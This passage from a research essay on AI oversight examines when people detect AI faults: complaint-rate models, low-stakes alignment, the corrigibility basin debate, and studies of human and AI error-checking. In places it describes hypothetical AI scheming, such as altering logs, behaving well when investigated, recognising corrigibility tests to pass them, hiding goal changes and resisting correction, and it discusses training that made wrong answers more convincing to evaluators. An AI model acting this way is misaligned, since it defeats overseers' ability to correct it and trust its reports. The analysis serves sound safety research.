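A quality can move from one row to another if somebody gathers extra information. A pathologist can examine the appendix after the operation, and a statistician can compare infants treated under the old software with those treated under the new. A trial in which half the readers follow the AI's advice on longevity would also provide this information, but it might take forty years. Somebody has to suspect that there is something to find before making these checks. The checks also require expertise, so the hospital loses the advantage of relying on ordinary users.

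### When consequences work as a check

Even in the second row, people learn from a failure only if they see the harm and connect it with the AI. A patient who recovers slowly sees the harm but blames the illness. The harm also has to show soon, because the AI keeps making the same mistake in the meantime.

The people who could correct the AI have to survive the harm and keep the power to correct it, and nobody must be hiding the harm. A supplier with a contract to protect might delete complaints, and a scheming AI might alter the logs or behave well whenever someone is investigating. Concealment can undo the other conditions by making an otherwise visible and easily traced harm hard to see and trace.

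*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) gives a precise version of the requirement that people survive their mistakes. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of the AI's decisions matters very little to people, and they care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In particular, the AI must be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people. A new kind of case may make the AI behave badly for a while, but developers retrain it on the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

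In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions. The largest loss any one decision can cause is ρ (rho), and k is the number of decisions the AI makes before it has learned from a given result. The goal is for the total loss, compared with what an aligned AI would have achieved, to grow no faster than ρk√T. If T becomes a hundred times larger, this limit becomes only ten times larger, so the permitted average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The product ρk is roughly the damage an AI can do before developers retrain it. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is enormous and the limit provides no useful guarantee.

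Christiano shows how ordinary training could meet this goal, but his argument assumes a perfectly accurate score for every decision. He can't prove the result for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. He also grants that nobody can compute scores this accurate, partly because it may take years to learn which decision was best. People therefore still have to recognize bad decisions when stakes are low, although they can do so late.

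They may fail to do so even if no single decision matters much. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin that world if people couldn't understand the steps. Some of the work in the table's third row is like this. Each infant's dose is only slightly wrong, and no doctor sees a disaster that would prompt an investigation.

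### How long before anyone looks

Suppose the hospital's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day about prescriptions, appointments and bills, and 1 in 500 harms somebody, or two a day. If people report 5% of the harms, the hospital gets one report every ten days on average. If it investigates after three reports, it will wait about 30 days, and by then the AI will have made about 60 harmful decisions.

In general, let N be the number of decisions a day, h the share that are harmful, q the share of harms that people report, and r the number of reports that sets off an investigation. The average wait is r/(N × h × q) days, and the average number of harmful decisions in that time is r/q. Changing one input at a time gives:

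| Change | Days until an investigation | Harmful decisions by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 |
| 10,000 decisions a day | 3 | 60 |
| 1 in 5,000 decisions harmful | 300 | 60 |
| People report 50% of harms | 3 | 6 |
| People report 0.5% of harms | 300 | 600 |
| One report is enough | 10 | 20 |

The number of decisions and the share that are harmful affect how long a fault takes to come to light, but not how many people it harms before then, because a rarer fault takes longer to discover but also harms people more slowly. The number harmed depends only on the share of harms that people report and how readily the hospital investigates. Reporting rates in medicine are often low.

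These are averages, and a hospital could be unlucky. If the harms and the reports occur independently, there is about a 6% chance that the third report takes more than 60 days, by which time the AI will have made about 120 harmful decisions.

The count also stops when the investigation begins, although the AI may still be running. If finding and repairing the fault takes two weeks, the AI makes another 28 harmful decisions. The number of decisions does matter here. A company that uses the same AI for 100,000 decisions a day gets its third report after about seven hours, but the AI then makes 2,800 harmful decisions during a two-week repair. Switching the AI off at once would help that company far more than collecting complaints faster. The hospital might not be able to switch its AI off safely if it had already retired the old software.

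Harms that are slow to appear add to the total in the same way. If each harm takes 90 days to appear, the reports come 90 days later, and the AI makes another 180 harmful decisions in the meantime.

So far, every report has been about a real harm. Suppose patients also complain mistakenly about 1 in 1,000 sound decisions, which adds about one complaint a day. The hospital now receives about three complaints every three days even if the AI is working perfectly, so three complaints are no longer evidence of a fault. It has to notice that complaints have risen from 1 a day to 1.1. After t days the fault has produced about 0.1 × t extra complaints, while the total varies by chance by about √t. The extra complaints reach twice that variation only after 400 days, when the AI has made 800 harmful decisions. If an investigator could immediately tell which complaints were mistaken, the wait would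 fall back to 30 days, so the wait depends heavily on how easily people can trace a harm to its cause.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the harmful decisions is irreversible, such as a fatal overdose. The chance of at least one irreversible decision among 60 harmful ones is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Even if the hospital investigates after a single report, the AI will have made about 20 harmful decisions by then, and the chance is about 18%. If the hospital waits for three reports, the chance stays below 1% only if no more than about 1 in 6,000 harmful decisions is irreversible. The hospital would do better to have a pharmacist approve every prescription for a dangerous drug, which means returning to inspection for the decisions where it matters most.

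After one patient dies, the hospital can still protect the next. If an AI gained enough power to prevent further correction, nobody could use what they had learned. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) compares this to building the first steam-powered vehicle in a world where a mistake kills the builder. The builder can study earlier steam pumps but has never heard of brakes, because pumps don't need them.

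### The basin of attraction

Some alignment researchers hope that corrigibility would keep mistakes survivable long enough to fix them. In a 2017 essay on corrigibility, Christiano starts his argument with what an AI does when it builds or modifies other AI systems. An ordinary agent wants its successors to share its own goals, so it passes on any error in those goals. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want it to know them better, so it helps correct its own errors, and its successors do the same.

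If this is right, developers don't have to give an AI exactly the right goals, because many imperfect starting points lead to the same good result. Mathematicians call such a set of starting points a basin of attraction. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

The AI has to start inside the basin. Christiano thinks this is feasible because an AI needs little understanding of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off-switch. More capable systems should predict this better. He contrasts such an AI with one that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. If those values differed even slightly, the two would become adversaries and the AI would have a reason to resist correction.

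Christiano calls the picture a simplification and grants that some small changes to an AI would throw it out of the ravine. He also says that an AI that learns corrigibility from training could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that the learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against this.

Max Harms develops the idea in *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), which proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal. Most goals give an AI a reason to resist change, but a nearly corrigible AI should help people make it fully corrigible. Harms infers from this that there is a basin of attraction around corrigibility.

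Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal because a second goal could make the AI resist correction again. If developers also trained it to be ethical and it learned a slightly wrong version of ethics, it might deceive them to protect that version while believing that it was acting well. For the same reason, Harms doubts Christiano's view that corrigibility would follow from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He expects developers to need a long period of experiments in which they gradually expose the AI to new tasks and retrain it whenever it behaves incorrigibly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called his agenda "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing down AI development would be much wiser.

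An AI's goals improve only if somebody notices an error and makes a change that removes it, whereas a marble rolls to the bottom of a basin by itself. A corrigible AI will help with both steps, but nobody will correct an error that neither the AI nor its overseers can see.

### When the visible problems run out

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, bases an objection on this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He agrees that engineers make most of their progress by building something, watching it fail, and fixing it. But he expects this method to remove every problem that developers can detect in a corrigible AI and then stop working before they have solved the main problems.

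He asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test it as often as they like, but only on a lake, and must promise the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The early versions leak, drag in the water or tip when loaded badly. The builder sees these faults on the lake and fixes them, and soon the ship passes every test.

Testing a ship on a lake leaves out most of the difficulty, because the lake has no ocean waves or salt and the bolts have not aged ten years. A good builder estimates the greatest stress that waves could put on the hull, works out how strong each part must be, and tests the parts separately at that strength. That takes a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. A builder who only fixes what goes wrong on the lake will not build a ship that survives an ocean storm, and one who makes random changes until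 each leak stops will do worse.

In Gillen's comparison, the lake stands for the period when an AI has little power, has learned little since its training and has not yet thought about improving itself. The storm stands for the period after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval and thought hard about why it does what it does. By then it might have dropped habits that kept its behaviour acceptable. Gillen also compares the AI to a person whose good behaviour rests on habits that please parents and teachers, and who gives up some of those habits after examining them.

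Gillen thinks AI developers are in a worse position than the shipbuilder, because they understand less about their product. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a model is to train against examples of it. The behaviour stops, but developers can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. He doesn't think corrigibility solves this, because even an AI that wants to help can only guess how it will change under conditions it hasn't met.

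One commenter argued that an AI which reasons well would keep accepting correction as long as people had good reason to correct it, because it would treat each correction as evidence about what they want. Gillen replied that this isn't enough, because people want corrigibility as protection against their own mistakes in designing the AI. If an AI accepts correction only because it is unsure what people want, it will stop once it is sure, even if a design mistake has made it sure of the wrong thing.

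Harms has since accepted that the picture of a basin hides a critical difficulty in his plan, partly because of conversations with Gillen.

### Does patching still help?

Gillen considers the reply that developers don't need certainty, because every problem they find and fix improves the odds, and better tools for looking inside models would let them find more. He agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly as the visible problems run out.

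To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which 90 show up in testing and 10 appear only under new conditions. Each remaining fault has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. With no repairs, disaster is almost certain. If developers properly repair all 90 visible faults, the risk falls to 40%. If 9 of those repairs only hide the fault, 19 faults remain and the risk is 62%. Patching helps a lot in both cases. Either way, though, the AI passes every test, so the developers can't tell which risk they face, and more testing under the same conditions won't lower it.

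They could change the conditions gradually. One commenter suggested taking the ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day and studying the sensor readings back on shore before going a little further. An AI's developers could likewise give it slightly more freedom, look for new problems, repair them, and repeat. If this revealed half of the ten hidden faults before they did any damage, and the developers repaired them properly, the 40% risk would fall to 23%.

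Gillen doubts that it would work so well. An AI that is better at research than people could discover that it would rather not accept correction, and it would know that saying so would lead to retraining. It could pass tests of corrigibility by recognising them as tests. Reading the AI's reasoning might not help much either, because an AI can't write down a change of mind before it has happened.

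Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice the change as it began and warn its developers. Gillen accepted that this was possible for some faults but thought most would appear suddenly. He said that people who stop approving of a habit usually do so as soon as they think about it. The commenter answered that people often take a long time to change their behaviour afterwards, and that those who lose their religion tend to lose it in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen granted that the comparison was fair and that a pastor who hears of the doubts early can sometimes change the outcome.

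Gradual exposure therefore works for faults that grow slowly in an AI that isn't hiding them. If the AI starts to misread its instructions slightly more often as its tasks get longer, developers who lengthen the tasks step by step will probably notice before the errors become serious. Gradual exposure does little to reveal a change of goals that the AI hides, because going slowly gives people more time to look but no more evidence. It can also miss faults that depend on conditions no safe trial includes, just as half an hour on a calm sea doesn't show a builder how a boat will handle a storm.

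Gillen concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports. He reached it by imagining ways an AI could pass every test and still go wrong later, and he acknowledges that someone who looks for such faults may imagine too many implausible ones. Nobody knows how many of a real AI's faults would appear suddenly or how many it would hide. Another commenter observed that an optimist might think the ocean is not so different from the lake, in which case a ship built to twice the necessary strength would be safe.

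Developers still have to decide when to stop testing and give the AI more power. A month without new problems could mean they have fixed everything, or that the remaining faults don't show under the conditions they have tried. In the best outcome Gillen foresees, they recognise at this point how little they can detect, and pause to develop AI systems whose beliefs and goals people can inspect directly.

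## Experiments in which people check AI work

Researchers have started to measure how many faults people can detect by giving them flawed AI work to check. In the study most relevant to noticing versus judging, the work people checked was a set of judgments made by an AI.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten points, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first watched twelve videos and scored them without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, participants saw each AI score with its reasons, rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong,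 without telling them about the altered scores.

The analysis covers 26 planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. They did a little better with scores that were too generous (51%) than with scores that were too harsh (40%). Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Catch rate |
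|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts let through nearly half of even the four-point errors, which replaced the AI's 1 with a 5 or its 5 with a 1.

Part of the reason is probably that their own judgments were imprecise. Working alone, they missed the reference score by 0.87 points on average, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Someone who is often a point out has little reason to object to a score two points from their own. To notice that a video has the wrong score, an expert has to judge the video, so noticing offered no way around the difficulty of judging. (One researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments, which is a weakness, but the experts separated bad scores from good ones about equally well under four other ways of setting them.)

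The experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when they faced a planted error and 17% of the time when the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. This matters less here because each expert had already scored the video, so one who spotted a wrong AI score could usually leave their own unchanged. Failing to revise would be a serious problem in a system where the AI's score takes effect unless somebody overrides it.

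One natural error was in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video put the copying of DNA in the wrong stage. In the first round, all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the error. One expert remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

### When flaws are rare

In the comparison that produced these rates, about a quarter of the AI's scores were planted errors. Few people would use a system that failed that often, so the table applies the same two rates to 1,000 outputs, a smaller share of which are flawed.

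| Flawed outputs in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 110 | 140 | 75 | 59% |
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 98 | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

If 20 outputs are flawed, somebody has to investigate 107 flags to find 9 of them. The share of outputs with a flaw falls only from 2% overall to about 1.3% among those that pass.

More checkers could help a lot if they made their mistakes independently. If twelve independent experts with these rates checked every output, and the team investigated whatever at least four of them flagged, they would catch 17 of the 20 flaws with about 25 false alarms. But people with similar training tend to miss the same things. If the meiosis error had been as easy to catch as the planted ones, twelve independent experts would all have missed it only about once in a thousand times, so it is more likely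 that none of them knew enough biology.

The table also assumes that the catch rate stays at 44% as flaws become rarer, but research on inspection suggests that it would fall. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which reports a field experiment in which people look for a rare type of white blood cell, describes the prevalence effect. When a target is rare, people tend to answer "not there" more often, so they miss more of the targets that are there. Checkers who work on the same stream of cases all experience the same low rate, so their misses can coincide, and averaging their answers may not remove the problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a related finding that people monitoring a system for a signal get worse at detecting it as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer.

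Some of this may be a reasonable response to how rare flaws are. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a checker who passes every output makes 20 mistakes, while one with the experts' rates makes 109, counting both misses and false alarms. Anyone who only wants to be right as often as possible will therefore stop flagging.

Signal detection theory makes this more exact. It assumes that each output makes the checker suspicious to some degree, more so on average if it is flawed, and that the checker flags everything above a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound outputs, one can calculate which threshold leads to the fewest mistakes. Using that threshold, a checker as discerning as the *EduPanel* experts would catch about a third of flaws when a quarter of outputs are flawed, but only about one flaw in 500 when 2% are. An organisation can lower the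 threshold by penalising misses more heavily than false alarms, but this also produces more false alarms.

People may also put in less effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can review, says that reviewers check less when errors are rare. If an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them flawed, and reviewers catch 44% of the flawed ones, they find about 9 and miss about 11. If a better AI produces 3,000 outputs with only 1% flawed, and the reviewers relax and catch 30%, they again find 9 but miss 21, so an institution that tracked only the errors it found would not notice that it was missing more.

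The time checkers have also matters. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

### Following what an agent did

An agent that works on the web leaves a record of its steps, which ought to give people more chances to notice a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites for its user and describes each action it takes. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

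In the first, participants gave the agent three errands and could step in at any time. The agent went wrong in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, and in five of ten to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. The third errand was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. The most common problem, which six participants encountered, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

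The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each type of summary was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This supports the concern that watching an AI work may not reveal its honest mistakes.

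For the third study, the researchers redesigned the display to link the checklist to the matching screenshots and steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They rejected two more correct answers with the old display than with the new one.

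People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Participants were also more confident with the new display, especially when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display and 4.2 among those who caught an error with the new one. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they provide no evidence that a clearer record helps people find more errors.

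The errors were also the agents' own in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which followed a human working with a team of AI agents that ran X-ray experiments. In three experiments, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. These figures understate what the human could have found, because the agents caught many errors themselves. The human often noticed that a result looked scientifically wrong, particularly in plots, while the agents often found the cause in code and logs. The human made only one repair. This division of work is close to what people hope for from corrigible AI, but it required the human to know what a sound result looks like.

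### Errors that show and errors that don't

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly compared visible failures with silent ones. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes failed the checks.

Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects. When they missed one, they were often highly confident, and they had usually checked the code in some way. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some produced evidence of it but misread it.

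This is good experimental evidence that noticing a failure can be easier than judging work. But the advantage came from the failing check rather than from anything people saw in the code, so it extends only to faults that someone has written a check for.

A visible failure may also make people more careful afterwards. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of AI. One recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and said the failure "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. It's unclear from the interviews how long such care lasts. If it fades quickly, people using an AI that rarely fails visibly will do little to check for its silent errors.

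### Which kinds of AI help improve checking

People can also check AI work with the help of another AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that searched the web correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, and individual people recruited online did so 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the fact-checker decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

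The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the AI's findings to people as they rated difficult sentences. Only one clearly made people more accurate than they were working alone. It listed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

When the AI had the right answer about a sentence, quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people with quotations did about as well as people without them (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. They could copy the verdict instead of checking the sentence against the quotations.

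One of the nine displays was a simple form of debate, which showed one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". It neither helped nor hurt. The debate had only one round, with no chance to reply, so this result is weak evidence about the longer debates described in the theory.

With quotations and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. When the researchers went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were alone.

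### Whether people check at all

Participants in these experiments checked AI work because they were asked to. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 about what they do without being asked. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

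Those who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would use up the time they were trying to save. Some had checked at first and stopped once the AI seemed reliable. People may overstate how often they check, and the survey can't show how thoroughly they do it.

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is an everyday way of noticing that an AI has gone wrong, and it takes almost no effort. But as Kelley and colleagues point out, people who rely on it may skip checking when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

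In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. Participants did not appear to give extra weight to failures on easy tasks, which might be a useful warning that something is wrong with the AI.

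People may also get worse at checking AI work the longer they use AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills and attention they need to oversee it. If this applies to AI agents, experiments that last an hour will overestimate how well the same people would check after a year of use.

### Work that training has made more convincing

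In most of these studies, the errors were accidental or deliberately planted. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, training on human approval had made the wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them. The evaluators were 35 people hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, plus ten engineering and computer science students who checked the programs.

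After the AI's training, the share of its wrong programs that evaluators approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training they could pass all three to five tests.

Later work has weakened the case that ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the passages short. On the questions about long passages, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer from the remaining text in about 86–88% of cases. The model that scored its answers during training never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer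 correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults in one of the three experiments. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't read everything.

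The human results show that hurried people can lose much of their ability to catch wrong answers when a model has learned to sound right. But they are weak evidence that standard training produces such a model when graders have the information they need. The repaired experiment suggests that a model may learn to give correct answers if that is the easier way to score well. The reply from Wen's team is still somewhat persuasive about the future, because people who grade work that is beyond them are in much the same position as the scoring model that was never given the passage.

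### Limits of the experiments

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Dong and colleagues left out any error that experts could not have verified from the video, which would have excluded one like the meiosis mistake. Planted errors could also be harder to catch, since an AI's real mistakes may come with muddled reasoning that exposes them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested AI checkers on psychology papers, says it is unknown how its planted errors compare with those in real papers. The seven errors that every AI missed were all deletions, which a checker can notice only by thinking of what should be there. Experiments also contain far more errors than ordinary work. A quarter of the scores in *EduPanel* and half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong. If the prevalence effect applies, people would catch a smaller share of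 errors in daily use.

None of the AI systems did work that humans couldn't check. Anyone with a browser can look up aquarium prices, and many participants in the last Magentic-UI study redid the task. This limit is hard to avoid because experimenters need to know the right answers to count the errors that checkers miss. They can imitate work that humans can't check by giving checkers less time or information than they have themselves, as Wen's team did with its time limits, or by choosing checkers with less expertise. Nobody knows how closely these conditions match a case in which no human has the answer.

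Hardly any study measures noticing and judging on the same items. *EduPanel* comes closest, but it measures judging by average error in points and noticing by catch rate, which have no common scale. A direct test would give two groups the same outputs, ask one group which of two outputs is better and the other whether anything is wrong with each, and score both groups against the same answers. The experiments also end within hours, so no participant used the AI's work for six months and saw whether anyone complained, although much of the case for noticing depends on what people learn that way.

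## Experiments in which AI systems look for errors

In the experiment with teaching videos, the AI flagged a biology mistake that all twelve human experts had accepted. AI checkers are also cheap. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the checker that caught the most cost about 30 cents a paper. AI might therefore make up for the errors people miss, provided it catches enough of them and doesn't bury them under false reports.

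In most tests of AI checkers, researchers give a model a document with known errors, usually a scientific paper, and ask for a list of errors or a full review. They then count how many of the known errors the model found, usually with the help of a second model that matches the first model's complaints to those errors. The known errors are either real mistakes that the papers' authors have admitted or errors that the researchers planted.

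False reports are harder to count. A paper isn't divided into a fixed number of items, so it has no natural false-alarm rate. Researchers often measure precision instead, which is the share of a checker's reports that are right. But a report that matches no known error may still be correct, because the paper may contain mistakes nobody has listed.

### The same papers a year apart

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested ten models on SPOT, a collection of 83 recent papers containing 91 errors. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, 59 with a correction and 32 with a retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, catching 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, or about 19 real errors among some 315 reports in a typical run. Four open models each caught less than 2% of the errors.

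Every report that matched no listed error counts as false in the precision figure. To check whether this was fair, specialists examined the reports by o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the papers. A mathematics paper had a gap in its central argument, but both models criticised only the one section that the gap didn't affect, and their criticisms were wrong. In a chemistry paper, o3 confused the acid's concentration before mixing with its concentration in the final mixture, and so wrongly claimed that the two values contradicted each other. The specialists found only one real error that wasn't on the list, a surface area given in the wrong unit.

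A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI review on 26 of these papers, all in mathematics or computer science, with 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of the errors (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which used the same model, caught 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper by theme and spends more computation on the harder parts. A reviewing agent checks each part with access to the whole paper, and another agent merges the reports and searches the web for signs that a cited paper or theorem doesn't exist. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

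Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's earlier best score of 21.1% beside these results, which makes the progress look larger than it was. That score covered all 91 errors, including duplicated images, none of which o3 caught. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors at least once in four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more leniently, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error, and they warn that the scores are not directly comparable. A newer model's training data may also have included some of the withdrawal notices. The gain from 16 to 26 is firmer evidence, because the papers, the model and the grading were the same.

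PAT has also found errors that nobody had listed. Google offered an earlier version to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Among those who answered a survey, 11.6% of the STOC authors and 35.4% of the ICML authors said it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. One described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". The survey drew only 857 responses, compared with over 4,700 submissions reviewed, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Still, the authors knew their papers better than any referee would, and PAT found errors they had missed.

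### What planted errors add

Errors that authors have admitted are scarce, so most researchers insert errors themselves. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert errors that would invalidate a key claim of a published machine-learning paper, producing 713 test cases. Five models then listed the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage in its top three in 19.2% of cases and in its top ten in 39.1%.

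Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, graded errors by severity. They had an AI map the claims and evidence in each of 257 papers, then used the map to plant 1,164 contradictions at various distances from a main claim. Their review system, which reads a paper in several passes before criticising it, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, and a smaller share the further the errors were from those claims.

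The same system did much worse on real errors in papers that their authors had withdrawn. It identified the stated error in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% if a similar complaint counted. The subject may explain part of the gap, since the system was built for machine learning and most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Planted contradictions can also stand out from the text around them. Human raters who read 50 of them thought that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences. These results suggest that, at least for AI checkers, planted errors can be considerably easier to catch than natural ones.

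*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Three models each reviewed the papers, both when asked for a referee report in a single sentence and when given detailed instructions on what to check. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with tools for checking sums, equations and citations.

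| Checker | Caught in astrophysics | Caught in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught over half of the SPOT errors in a single call, but about one in nine here when the request was short. The catch rate therefore depends on the request and the errors as well as the model. Even the three strongest systems missed 27% to 43% of the errors that the researchers rated as subtle.

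AI checkers missed some errors because they didn't open the cited papers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could download the papers that an astrophysics paper cited but never did. Skepthical has to open cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models were already familiar with the cited work.

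### Catching errors and ranking papers

An AI that is good at judging quality isn't necessarily good at noticing errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the same systems on both skills in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. To measure judgement, they took pairs of conference papers where one had done much better in citations, awards or referees' scores. They counted a system as right if it made more complaints about the weaker paper, so guessing would score 50%. To measure noticing, they planted errors in papers from eight fields.

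| System | Ranked the pair correctly | Caught planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 83% | 71.6% |
| Reviewer3 | 80% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single prompt | 80% | 31.0% |

Reviewer3, a commercial service, ranked papers almost as well as the best system but caught little more than a third as many errors. It makes only a few high-priority comments on each paper, which is enough to separate strong papers from weak ones but leaves many errors unmentioned. Ranking papers well is therefore poor evidence that an AI reviewer would notice a specific mistake.

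The two columns have no common scale, and the ranking task was fairly easy because the pairs came from the top and bottom of the range. Comparing two decent papers would be harder. Even so, the results don't support a general rule that noticing errors is easier for AI systems than judging quality.

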